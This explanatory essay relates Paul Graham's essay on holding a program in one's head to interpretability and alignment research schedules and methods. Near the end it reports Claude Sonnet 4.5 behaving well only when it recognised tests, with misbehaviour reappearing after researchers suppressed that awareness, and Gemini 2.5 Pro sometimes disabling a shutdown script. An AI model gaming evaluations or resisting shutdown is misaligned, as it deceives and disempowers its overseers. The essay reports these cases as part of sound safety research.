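# Paul Graham's "Holding a Program in One's Head" and alignment research

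## What Graham's essay argues

Paul Graham published *Holding a Program in One's Head*, an essay on how programmers think, on his website in August 2007. Graham is a programmer and essayist who created Yahoo's online-store software and later co-founded Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. He argues that a good programmer can keep a whole program in mind and change it there, that this takes long stretches of uninterrupted work, and that most organizations make it hard to do.

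Graham's title is easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *Holding a Program in Your Head* (2007), a trade-press report from that October, replaces "One's" with "Your", and many people now remember the essay as being about holding "a problem in your head". SICPers' *Holding a problem in your head* (2007), a reply by a physicist and programmer, has those words in its title. Replacing "program" with "problem" does little harm, since Graham himself starts from mathematicians and their problems. It also suits alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and remain safe. Some people in that field have made much the same argument about their own work, though they often need to keep in mind a problem that doesn't involve a program.

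### From mathematics to code

Graham argues that mathematicians get to know a problem so well that they can move around in it mentally, as most people can walk through the memory of their childhood home. They don't work out answers on paper the way schoolchildren learn to. Programming at its best is similar, because the programmer has the whole program in mind and can rearrange it at will. He thinks this is most useful at the start of a project, when the programmer may still want to solve the problem another way or switch to a better one.

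Graham says programmers need to hold their code in their heads because "your code is your understanding of the problem you're exploring", so they really understand the problem only while the code is in mind. This doesn't follow if the code literally is the understanding, since a copy on a disk would then do just as well. He must mean that code records an understanding, which somebody has to bring back to mind before using it. The computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument in 1985, saying that programmers hold the theory of a program in their minds and that the text and documentation carry too little of it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues the opposite, at least for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit programs. Such an agent retains nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be stored outside it, mainly in the code, where anyone can also run and check it.

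Graham uses "loading" to mean getting a program back into mind well enough to change it freely. He says this takes half an hour at best at the start of a working day, and days after a few months away. He treats this time as fixed for every fresh start, so fewer, longer sessions leave more time for work. If a day has *T* working hours and *n* starts, and each start takes *r* hours to load the program, then *T* − *nr* hours remain for work. At half an hour per start, an unbroken eight-hour day leaves seven and a half hours, while eight separate one-hour sessions leave four. Graham does not make this calculation himself, and it overstates the loss when a programmer still has the program in mind after a break, as he thinks happens with some breaks.

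Graham then makes a much less well supported claim, that ordinary programmers in typical offices never get into this state and therefore never really understand the problems they are solving. He admits to putting it dramatically. He offers no evidence, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the amount of working software that typical offices produce.

### Eight practices

Graham lists eight things that help programmers hold a program in their heads. Two of them, avoiding distractions and working in long stretches, are about time. He thinks the danger of a distraction depends more on how much it scrambles the mind than on how long it lasts. A programmer can go out for a sandwich without forgetting the code, but the wrong interruption can wipe it out in thirty seconds. Scheduled interruptions may be worse than unexpected ones, because programmers won't start on something hard if they have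 a meeting in an hour. He has heard of people programming for 36 hours straight, but he has managed only about 18 and works best in sessions of no more than 12. He grants that breaks can help too, since the unconscious mind sometimes solves a problem during a rest.

Matt Jankowski, a programmer who had moved into running a consultancy, tested this advice against his own week in *A bullet in your programs head*. For programming, he agreed with Graham about distraction. But he could switch fairly freely between invoices, email and calls to clients, because each task was small and needed little context, and his contract proposals improved when he left them and came back. Although this is one man's experience, interruptions seem to do more harm when a task requires a person to have more in mind at once, as Graham's explanation would predict.

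Four more practices make the program smaller, or at least make it take up less room in the head:

- Use succinct languages. A shorter program is easier to load. A programmer can go further and build the program in layers, each serving as a language for the one above, so that only the top layer has to stay in mind.
- Keep rewriting. This often gives a cleaner design, but Graham would recommend it anyway, since nobody can rewrite a program without understanding it completely.
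- Write rereadable code, with oneself as the main reader. Code for other people may need spreading out like an introductory textbook; code for quick reloading can be dense.
- Start small. Familiar parts of a program can become black boxes, which a programmer uses without thinking about their insides, but at the outset there are no familiar parts. Graham would therefore begin with a prototype that solves a piece of the problem, and leave the full specification aside.

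The obvious objection is that nobody can hold a large program in their head. Commenters on the forum MetaFilter raised it within hours, in the discussion *it's only when you have your code in your head* (2007). One described a college class in which the professor made half the students plan their program in pseudo-code, an informal outline of the steps, before writing any real code. Everyone in that half finished before the students who had started coding right away, and their code had fewer logic flaws on average. This was a single class, recalled years later by someone in the faster group, and student exercises are small. But others in the thread gave a better answer to the objection than doubting the anecdote. They argued that outlines and flowcharts turn parts of a program into black boxes, and that a programmer needs to keep in mind everything at one level of abstraction. Graham concedes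 this in his remark about the top layer. "The whole program" then has to mean the whole program at some level of description, which is a more believable claim than the stronger one his title suggests.

The physicist at SICPers had a different objection. He agreed about loading, but he also wanted a rough model of the problem outside his head, made as quickly and carelessly as possible, preferably on a whiteboard. Drawing it helped him load the problem, and afterwards it gave him a record of the details he forgot while working on another part. For one tool he built at Oxford, he photographed the whiteboard and made the picture his desktop background, so he could see it with one keystroke. He also disliked rewriting for its own sake, because finished code makes it harder to see the problem apart from the existing solution.

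Experiments on memory give Graham some support. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) studied people mentally running programs on particular inputs. Participants could remember about seven variables and their values, and under load they began to swap values between variables. The paper recommends tools that let programmers store this information outside their heads. These findings don't refute Graham, because he was describing the familiar structure of a program its author has worked on for weeks, not a list of arbitrary values. But they suggest that even a programmer who can mentally walk around a program like a house evidently doesn't hold every detail of it in mind.

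The last two practices, working in small groups and not letting several people edit the same piece of code, concern ownership. Graham writes that a programmer's view tends to stop at the edge of the code he owns, so a project with fewer programmers can change more completely, and a project with one can change all at once. Programmers also understand other people's code less well than their own, because they have only read it, and they cannot safely redesign what others are still working on. They would need permission, but the larger obstacle is that they do not even let themselves think of such changes. Graham compares redesigning shared code to changing laws, and redesigning one's own code to suddenly seeing the other reading of an ambiguous picture. If a project needs several people, he recommends giving each of them a separate component.

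This advice drew the most resistance. InfoQ pointed out that it contradicts shared ownership of code, a common rule in the agile methods that many software teams were then adopting. SICPers thought a team of one was the wrong ideal and put the minimum at two, because someone working alone tends to settle on the first solution that comes to mind, and having to explain it to another person, even one who says nothing, can be enough to reveal its flaws. Jankowski also wanted a second developer to approve code before it went live.

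When the essay resurfaced years later on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the first person to reply said that authors miss faults in their own code because they see what they meant to write. Another commenter had studied under a tutor who taught from her own textbook and paid a reward for finding errors. It was never her best students who claimed the reward, but those who had to study every word. A third commenter noted that most of the world's code is in maintenance, often with its author long gone. One programmer who takes over such code described adding comments, then adding tests, then restructuring it, until it was effectively his. His experience undercuts Graham's claim that nobody ever understands another person's code as well as his own, although his method was a form of the rewriting Graham recommends.

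Most of these objections don't refute Graham's main point about ownership, because he was asking who can redesign a program, while his critics were mostly asking who can find its mistakes. Having a single author and a good reviewer would address both concerns.

### Interchangeable people

Graham observes that programmers often follow all eight practices by accident. For example, a programmer has an idea that his company has not approved, so he works on it alone at night, for hours at a time, in whatever language he likes, and keeps rewriting it because he cares about it. Graham says official projects often get all eight wrong.

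He attributes this to the way organizations treat people as interchangeable parts, which works for tasks that many people can do side by side. He notes that for most of history a drilled army could beat a crowd of braver individual warriors. But "having ideas is not very parallelizable", and programs are ideas. He concludes that good programmers will be at odds with a large organization, and that their bad manners (missing obligations and preferring to work alone) come from the demands of the work. He is unsure about the remedy, but suggests that companies could perhaps run their programming departments by different rules, or stop developing ideas and buy them instead. He more firmly advises startups to attack big companies on problems that "have to be solved in one big brain".

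Part of this is true only by definition. Graham calls it a tautology that organizations dislike depending on individual genius, since not depending on it is part of what the word means, and he limits the point to "our current concept" of an organization. A tautology cannot show that any actual company stops its programmers from thinking, and plenty of companies depend on one or two people. Robin (2007), in *Having Ideas Is Not Very Parallelizable*, posted the sentence about ideas on the blog Snarkmarket within the month. One commenter there took the essay for a manifesto of software auteurism, after the film critics who treated the director as a film's true author. Another thought it could pass for an attack on open-source software, which many people write together.

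Graham had seen how long he took to get back into a program, how many hours he could work, which interruptions made him lose his place, and how programmers around him behaved. He had long experience, and many programmers recognized themselves in his account. He inferred that typical offices prevent understanding, that several authors always understand a piece of code less well than one would, and that ideas are hard to divide. He gives no data for these inferences and doesn't count or compare projects. The night-time projects that people hear about are also likely to be the ones that worked. Graham had a stake in the conclusion too, since he invested in startups and was telling startups why big companies are weak.

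### Alignment research and the essay

Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sorts most current alignment research into three kinds in *Returning to ARC*. Some researchers study how training shapes an AI model's behaviour in situations the training did not cover. Some build monitoring and controls so that a system that tried to escape human control would fail. Others look for signs that a model has aims its developers never intended.

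Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, contributes mainly to the search for such signs. Researchers in its "mechanistic" branch look for the algorithms a model has learned. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda, a researcher in that branch, compared this work to starting from a compiled program, the form a machine runs, and working back to source code a person can read. In one small case, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers as a clock does, with the total wrapping around, and found that it added them using sines and cosines.

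Theory work, or conceptual work, relies mainly on concepts, arguments and mathematics. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC describes a method that uses the weights of a simple neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running it on a sample of them. On average over many possible settings of the weights, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. ARC hopes eventually to use this approach to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test.

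The link between these fields and Graham's essay is mostly a shared argument, with little or no citation. His other essays circulate among people who work on AI safety. *A reading list for generalists*, which one of them compiled for colleagues, includes five pieces by Graham among its eighteen items, but not this essay. Nor is it among the fifteen that readers recommend in *Suggestion: Read Paul Graham*, a thread on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's informal writing appears. Ben Kuhn's *attention is your scarcest resource*, also on LessWrong, is about managing programmers and uses the phrase "the top idea in your mind", which is the title of a different Graham essay.

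Some alignment writing makes Graham's argument without naming him. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the alignment theorist tsvibt tells newcomers to stay with the fundamental questions for as long as it takes and to doubt the way others have posed them. He warns that reading will not be enough: "You cannot read the understanding that you need." Graham makes nearly the same distinction between code one has read and code one has written. *The Power (and limits?) of Chunking* leaves open whether the mathematics that alignment may need has to be in one head all at once, or whether a person of average intelligence could work it out in twenty years by writing everything down.

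The closest parallel is *Draft/WIP: The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a LessWrong post. It proposes that a new concept can only come from someone who holds all its parts in mind at once, and that people can hold roughly four to seven parts, or a few more with a whiteboard. An idea with thirty parts would be out of reach until somebody explained clusters of them so well that each cluster counted as one part. Graham wanted succinct languages and layered programs for the same reason. The two differ on offices. The post recommends putting alignment researchers under one roof, as at Bell Labs, so that anyone can walk down the hall and ask the inventor of an idea how it works, whereas Graham describes programmers who growl at people who interrupt them.

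## What interruptions and meetings cost

Whether a researcher should discourage or welcome visitors depends partly on how much working time a visit takes away. The time left for work is roughly *T* − *nr*, where *T* is the time available excluding meetings, *n* is the number of unbroken sessions, and *r* is the reload time, which the researcher spends at the start of each session getting the problem back into their head.

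With a reload cost of half an hour, an eight-hour day comes out like this:

| Day | Time available | Sessions | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meetings | 8 hours | 1 | 7.5 hours |
| A one-hour meeting at midday | 7 hours | 2 | 6 hours |
| A one-hour meeting at the end | 7 hours | 1 | 6.5 hours |
| Four evenly spaced one-hour meetings | 4 hours | 5 | 1.5 hours |

Four meetings take up half the day but remove four-fifths of the useful time, because they leave five 48-minute sessions and reloading takes 30 minutes of each. On a day with one meeting, moving it from midday to the end of the day saves half an hour of reloading.

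These figures assume that every meeting makes people completely lose track of their work, whereas Graham says a programmer can go out for a sandwich without losing the code in his head. If people needed only six minutes to recover after the midday meeting, they would have 6.4 useful hours instead of 6. The formula also counts ten useful half-hours as equal to one five-hour stretch, which is doubtful for hard work.

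### How people resume work

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber studied how long programmers take to get back into a program after a break. They used editing-software logs of about 10,000 sessions from 85 programmers, 12 of them at one company and the rest volunteers. A new session began whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes without activity, and the researchers timed how long the programmer then took to make a first change to the code. This took less than a minute in only 10% of sessions, and more than 30 minutes in about 30%.

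Half an hour is therefore a realistic reload time, though probably a high estimate. In *Programmer Interrupted*, a later summary for programmers, Parnin writes that they usually take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing again. If reloading takes 15 minutes, the day with four meetings has 2.75 useful hours instead of 1.5. The true reload time may be even shorter, because some of the programmers were probably starting new tasks or hunting for bugs, and Parnin and Rugaber treat their times as an upper limit on how long resuming takes. But programmers may make a first change before they have the whole program in mind again, so loading in Graham's sense could take longer than Parnin and Rugaber measured.

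The effort of reloading a program into one's head also varies with how someone stops. Programmers at the company went back to the function they had last been editing in only 17% of sessions. When they did, they started editing within a minute 35% of the time. Programmers usually had to look at several places in the code before changing anything. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. Some programmers leave a deliberate error in their code so that it won't compile until they have dealt with whatever they were afraid of forgetting.

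Interruptions do the most damage when a person is holding the most in memory, and Parnin reports that programmers often need at least seven minutes to get from that point to one where stopping is easier. An interruption may therefore do much less damage if the colleague can wait ten minutes.

People seem to lose very little time to interruptions when a task gives them little to hold in their heads. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager just back from holiday. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails using a simple fact sheet. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. The questions were about personnel in one batch and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

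Not counting the interruptions themselves, people took 22.8 minutes for the quiet batch and 20.3 and 20.6 minutes for the two interrupted batches. When interrupted, they made no more mistakes, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress, about 9 on a 20-point scale against 7. The researchers think people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, which may hide the time they need to reload the task. Most people can hurry through an email about internships, but it is much less clear that they can speed up their understanding of a program.

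Experiments with code have had more mixed results. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 students while they wrote, read and reviewed short pieces of C++. On-screen messages from someone in authority slowed their reading of code, and the effect on reviewing depended on the combination of interruptions. The students said they felt more stress when somebody came in to ask a question, although the wristbands they wore indicated less.

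Ma and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the length of an interruption made no difference, as Graham had argued. The same research found that people suffered more when they switched tasks by choice than when others interrupted them, so researchers who keep checking messages cause some of the loss themselves.

### Makers and managers

Two years after the essay on holding programs in mind, Graham (2009) distinguished two ways of dividing up a day. Managers cut it into hours and by default change what they are doing every hour, so they only need an empty slot to hold a meeting. Makers, such as programmers and writers, prefer units of at least half a day, because an hour is barely enough to get started. Graham thinks each schedule works well on its own, but problems arise when a manager, who usually has more power, arranges meetings for a maker. Coffee with a stranger who might turn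 out to be useful barely disrupts the manager's day, but Graham says the maker loses half a day to it.

Graham's figure of half a day is much more than the formula gives. In the example above, a one-hour meeting in the middle of the day took up an hour and a half, including reloading. The loss reaches half a day only if the remaining pieces of the day are too short for hard work, or if people don't use time they could have used. Graham assumes some of both. He says that a meeting can break an afternoon into two pieces, each too small to do anything hard in, and that knowing about the meeting makes him slightly less likely to start something ambitious in the morning.

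Experimental evidence supports the second assumption. *When an hour feels shorter* (Tonietto, Malkoc and Nowlis, 2019) reports eight studies on the time before a scheduled appointment. People expected this time to feel shorter than the same amount of free time, did fewer things in it, and were less likely to start a long task, even when they had enough time for it and would have earned more by doing it.

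*Time is not on your side*, a WashU news article about the research, gives some of the numbers. In one study, 200 people with an hour to spare chose between a 30-minute job for $2.50 and a 45-minute job for $5. Those with an appointment at the end of the hour felt they had about eight minutes less. In another, students who had a strict five minutes before an appointment completed 1.86 small tasks on average, against 2.38 for students who had "about five minutes" to themselves. In a third study, at O'Hare airport in Chicago, passengers were less willing to take a 15-minute survey if they had half an hour before boarding than if they had an hour. This is weaker evidence because the passengers with half an hour really did have less time.

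These effects support Graham's explanation, but they are too small by themselves to turn a one-hour meeting into a lost half-day. They could still matter a lot for research. Tonietto and colleagues found that the effect weakened when people could easily split the longer task into parts, so it should be strongest for someone working on a problem that can't be split.

Cancelling meetings at the last minute doesn't fully solve the problem. Rutgers' *Why a Canceled Meeting Feels so Liberating* describes later research, led by Tonietto, in which an unexpectedly free hour felt longer than one that had always been free. People then chose longer activities, but these could be productive or a waste of time, and Tonietto warns that a very late cancellation can push people towards leisure.

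Graham scheduled meetings so they wouldn't interrupt his work. He met the founders he advised at the end of his working day. While running his startup in the 1990s, he programmed from dinner until about 3 a.m., slept until 11, then did business until dinner.

Matuschak (2022), in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, describes a similar arrangement for his own design research. For a year he recorded his mental energy when his watch prompted him at random times, and it was highest between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. He now does his creative work in one block of six or seven hours from early morning and almost never accepts a meeting before 2 p.m. He says he gets more done this way than he used to in nine or ten hours spread over the day.

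Matuschak still takes five-minute breaks. Washing dishes barely disturbs his concentration, but after looking at his phone he has to start again, which fits Graham's point about the sandwich. For 40 days he also chose at random whether to work for 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes between breaks. The two longer intervals gave him almost an hour more working time a day, but he rated his focus as shallow about twice as often with 55 minutes as with 25, mainly late in the block. These are one man's ratings of himself, but if other people's energy also falls in the afternoon, they lose even less to a meeting at the end of the day than the formula suggests.

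### The top idea in one's mind

A meeting can also reduce how much people think about a problem outside working hours. Graham (2010), in *The Top Idea in Your Mind*, argues that most people have one idea at a time that their thoughts drift towards, in the shower for example, and that hard problems need this kind of thinking. He had noticed that startups got much less done while they were raising money, and that the time spent meeting investors was too short to explain it. He concluded that money had become the founders' top idea, so their thoughts no longer drifted towards their other problems.

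Graham says disputes have the same effect. Isaac Newton, for example, complained that critics in Liège had made him "a slave to Philosophy". A biographer thought this an overreaction, since Newton had sent them only five replies in a year, totaling fourteen printed pages. Graham sympathizes with Newton, because he kept thinking about the controversy when he wanted to think about other things. If Graham is right, a half-hour argument about budgets could distract a researcher for the rest of the evening. A meeting about the research problem itself might have the opposite effect, by keeping the researcher's mind on that problem.

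Psychologists have studied part of this as incubation, which means setting a problem aside before trying it again. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that such breaks help. They helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when people filled them with demanding tasks. For some word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest.

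In *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, a newer analysis of 52 studies, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that breaks had an average benefit of about 0.39 standard deviations, with no clear difference between demanding and undemanding breaks. There is therefore good evidence that breaks help, but mixed evidence that a demanding meeting spoils the benefit. Neither analysis tests whether people have only one top idea at a time.

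None of the studies of interruptions, appointments or breaks measures months of research. Mark and colleagues timed batches of email that took about 20 minutes, and Ma and colleagues studied each student for two hours. Parnin and Rugaber had recordings from some programmers over several months, but they timed how each session began and did not measure what the programmers understood by the end. Graham's claim that reloading a program can take days after a few months away rests on his own experience. No study in this literature compares the discoveries of researchers who have many meetings with those of researchers who have few.

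### Switching between AI agents

AI agents are a newer source of interruptions for programmers, because an agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports that people waiting for an agent try to monitor it while doing something else, rather than fully switching tasks. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once and have to coordinate them, monitor them and recover the context after each interruption.

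AI tools appear to have had a modest overall effect on context switching so far. In a survey for *Evolving with AI* (2026), 25.8% of developers said they switched context more often because of AI tools, 21% said less often, and 53.2% noticed no change. One developer switched less because he no longer had to leave his work to search the web. In activity logs, switching rose slightly among people who used AI and fell slightly among those who didn't.

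Agents also do worse when they have to switch between tasks. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks, each in two versions. In one, the agent worked on the task from start to finish, and in the other it also had to work on parts of four other unfinished tasks from the same project. Switching lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points, even though the files for each task stayed exactly as the agent had left them. The agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done.

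Stress and dread of the next appointment presumably don't explain this. Some of the harm from switching may come simply from keeping several half-finished tasks in one memory, although agents and people could fail for different reasons. Chang and colleagues added software that picked out the relevant history and kept a short summary of each task, much like a programmer's notes. Completion rose by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

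### The case for meetings

Kuhn, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in March 2025 that he had spent his few most productive weeks there coordinating other people on crisis projects with urgent deadlines. He cleared his schedule and spent more than six hours a day running meetings, asking for updates and deciding what mattered next. He did this partly to save time, but he thought it even more important that the project became "the top idea in my mind". When a project wasn't his top idea, he tended to keep it running without asking whether its goals should change. Kuhn's days full of meetings helped him keep the project in his head, which is what Graham wanted programmers to achieve by avoiding meetings.

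In one of Kuhn's examples, Anthropic was preparing to train a model on newly delivered chips, and one aspect of their performance was poor. The company supplying the computing power put many people on the problem, but Anthropic had given it an outdated performance test, so they worked on the wrong improvements until somebody noticed. More uninterrupted time would not have helped those engineers. Kuhn and his counterpart at the supplier spoke every day at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. to share news faster.

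The formula can account for the wasted work that a meeting prevents. A daily midday meeting that cuts useful time from 7.5 hours to 6 is worthwhile if people would otherwise spend more than a fifth of their useful time on the wrong thing, assuming the meeting prevents all of that waste. A meeting at the end of the day leaves 6.5 hours, so the threshold falls to about 13%. In a crisis with tens of people and incomplete information, more than a fifth of the work would plausibly be spent on the wrong thing.

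The first team Kuhn managed at Anthropic replaced daily written updates with two live meetings a week, because he found the meetings much better at making sure everyone knew the same things. Above about ten people, he could no longer track everything in enough detail and had to hand over the management of parts of the project. He also warns that leaders can change people's tasks too often, since switching disrupts their work. He suggests having people work on each of the top few priorities at once, so that nobody has to move if the third priority becomes the first.

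These were engineering projects, and Kuhn was describing the weeks that went best. Someone already had much of the missing information, and a meeting could get it to whoever needed it. In research, often nobody has the missing idea yet. A meeting may still help someone find it, but Kuhn's experience doesn't show how often that happens.

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, has tried to get the benefits of both schedules. Its campus team expects members to answer messages almost immediately and to walk over to a colleague's desk when they need something. They still manage to concentrate, partly by working in pairs. According to one member, a pair copes much better when someone loses track of the work for a minute or two, presumably because the other person hasn't. Pairing works for programming, planning and legal work, but he finds it very hard to write a long text with someone else. The team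 that runs the LessWrong site protects long stretches of work more carefully. Its leader does much of his concentrated work outside office hours so that he is available during them.

Lightcone also argues that long stretches alone can cause interruptions later. If a designer finishes thirty drawings in seclusion and hands them all over at once, the engineers will have questions while the designer is in the middle of the next project. Showing them the first drawing early would also have been an interruption, but a less disruptive one if it revealed a mistake that the other twenty-nine would have repeated.

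### Which work suits which schedule

A maker's schedule is best when one person has to keep many connected details in mind and can work for days without needing to know what others have found. Designing a program or proving a theorem is often like this. A manager's schedule is best when the relevant facts are spread among many people and change from day to day, as they did in the crises Kuhn described. Short, self-contained tasks such as email suit either schedule, although constant interruptions make them more stressful.

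For ordinary projects, Graham and Kuhn disagree less than their essays suggest. Kuhn's standard advice to a project leader is to hold one 30-minute meeting a week. Under the formula, this takes at most one of each participant's 37.5 useful hours in a five-day week, including reloading. The people who coordinate lose far more. Kuhn says that running part of a large project substantially reduces a person's own technical output, and he thinks this is often worth it.

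## What interpretability and theory researchers must keep in mind

Graham wanted to hold in his head a program he had written himself. Interpretability researchers study a program that nobody wrote, because training set its weights, and theorists often have no program to study.

### A program too large for any head

The idea that understanding a model means holding it in mind predates today's large models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he tried to separate the meanings. In the strictest sense, which he called simulatability, a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Given an input and the parameters, they could work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. This is stricter than Graham's standard, since a programmer can know a program's structure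 without tracing every calculation.

Lipton argued that simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is harder to take in than a small neural network if it has enough inputs, even though people often call linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque. A large model can still make each prediction in a few steps, as a decision tree does when it follows one path through thousands of branches. People may disagree about how much time is reasonable for working through a prediction, but Lipton thought that, given the limits of human cognition, their answers would differ by no more than several orders of magnitude. Today's leading models are far too large to simulate by any of these standards.

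His second standard, decomposability, requires only that each part of a model have an intuitive explanation. Graham's black boxes rely on something similar, because a programmer can ignore the inside of a part only after learning what it does. But Lipton warned that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Neural networks have a similar problem. As *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

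Interpretability researchers reduce how much they have to hold in their heads by studying small models or one behaviour at a time. They also try to name components so that they can treat them as black boxes. Graham's programmer starts small too, but he grows his program from there. The interpretability researcher cuts a small piece out of a finished program and then has to show that the piece produces the behaviour being studied.

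### A circuit with twelve nodes

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. They forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as single neurons, joined by nonzero weights. To test a circuit, they froze every node outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

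In one task the model has to close a string. Python text that opens with a double quotation mark must end with a double one, and text that opens with a single mark must end with a single one. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Early in the network, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one.
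2. In a later layer, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the point where the string has to close, and the model predicts the matching mark.

A person can easily keep this in mind because the explanation reduces the twelve nodes to where the string opened and which mark opened it. Twelve separate nodes would exceed the seven or so values that people could remember in the program-tracing experiments.

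Researchers with such an explanation in mind can work out what a change would do, much as Graham's programmer can. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and takes a high average to mean a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise it. Both caused the model to make mistakes, and the long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

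The team interpreted three favourable cases, circuits chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day on each. The explanation of the string circuit covers 9 of the 41 edges between its main components and the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data. The components in the bracket explanation have 283 edges, and other components that it leaves out have 1,217 more. The account a researcher can hold in their head therefore covers only one behaviour on one kind of input.

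At nine edges a day, one person would need about 3,000 years to go through a sparse model with ten million nonzero weights this way, although familiar components would presumably speed things up. Automation may help more. *Individual Parameters* found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models, but not in dense ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined an AI agent that designs its own experiments on circuits, and found that the agent's apparent agreement with human explanations hid deeper problems in judging its work. Someone still has to understand an agent's explanation well enough to check it.

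Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to explain a frontier model fully. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, more uninterrupted time wouldn't help researchers, because there would be no short explanation to hold in their heads.

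Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, is more hopeful. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he argued in a 26,000-word blog post that researchers have been misreading the tangled structures in neural networks. His example is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. He thinks it detects a V shape they share. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. If Cammarata is right, researchers could turn many more parts of large models into black boxes, but one reinterpreted neuron is weak evidence of how many parts they could treat this way.

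### Short loops

Advice from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, seems at first to oppose Graham's. In 2025 he told newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and switch projects after each sprint unless the current one looks truly promising. Within a project, he wants them to make a new plot every few minutes if the experiments allow it, and to try another approach after two hours without learning anything.

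Nanda worries most that researchers will fool themselves. Graham hardly considers this, perhaps because a programmer who misunderstands a program often finds out when they run it. An interpretability researcher can hold a clear, elegant but false explanation in their head for months, and immersion may make it more convincing.

Nanda's team changed its research for a similar reason. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components in the hope that each has a clear meaning. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team could measure how well the components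 reproduced the activity, but not whether this was useful.

Some interpretability researchers learned more after adopting proxy tasks, objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. They found sparse autoencoders useful for generating unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

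Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that researchers can intervene usefully on a model while understanding little of how it works. In the company's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but this was because it had become good at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team recorded its internal activity on two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. This partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognized a test, though they had to consider whether their intervention had side effects.

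DeepMind's team needed even less to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by a conflict between finishing its task and allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Short loops like these reduce what a researcher has to keep in mind and limit how long anyone can pursue an idea without a check, but they still leave room for immersion. A researcher can spend all ten working days of a sprint absorbed in one problem, and Nanda tells newcomers to make time for deep focus. His team's main checks are also infrequent. During open-ended exploration, its researchers stop at least once every few days to ask what the big idea is, and aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction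 is working.

Frequent changes of project do use up time. If it takes two days to get into a new problem, that is a fifth of a two-week sprint but only a twentieth of a project of 40 working days. Successive sprints on related problems would lose less time, because much of what the researcher already has in their head remains useful.

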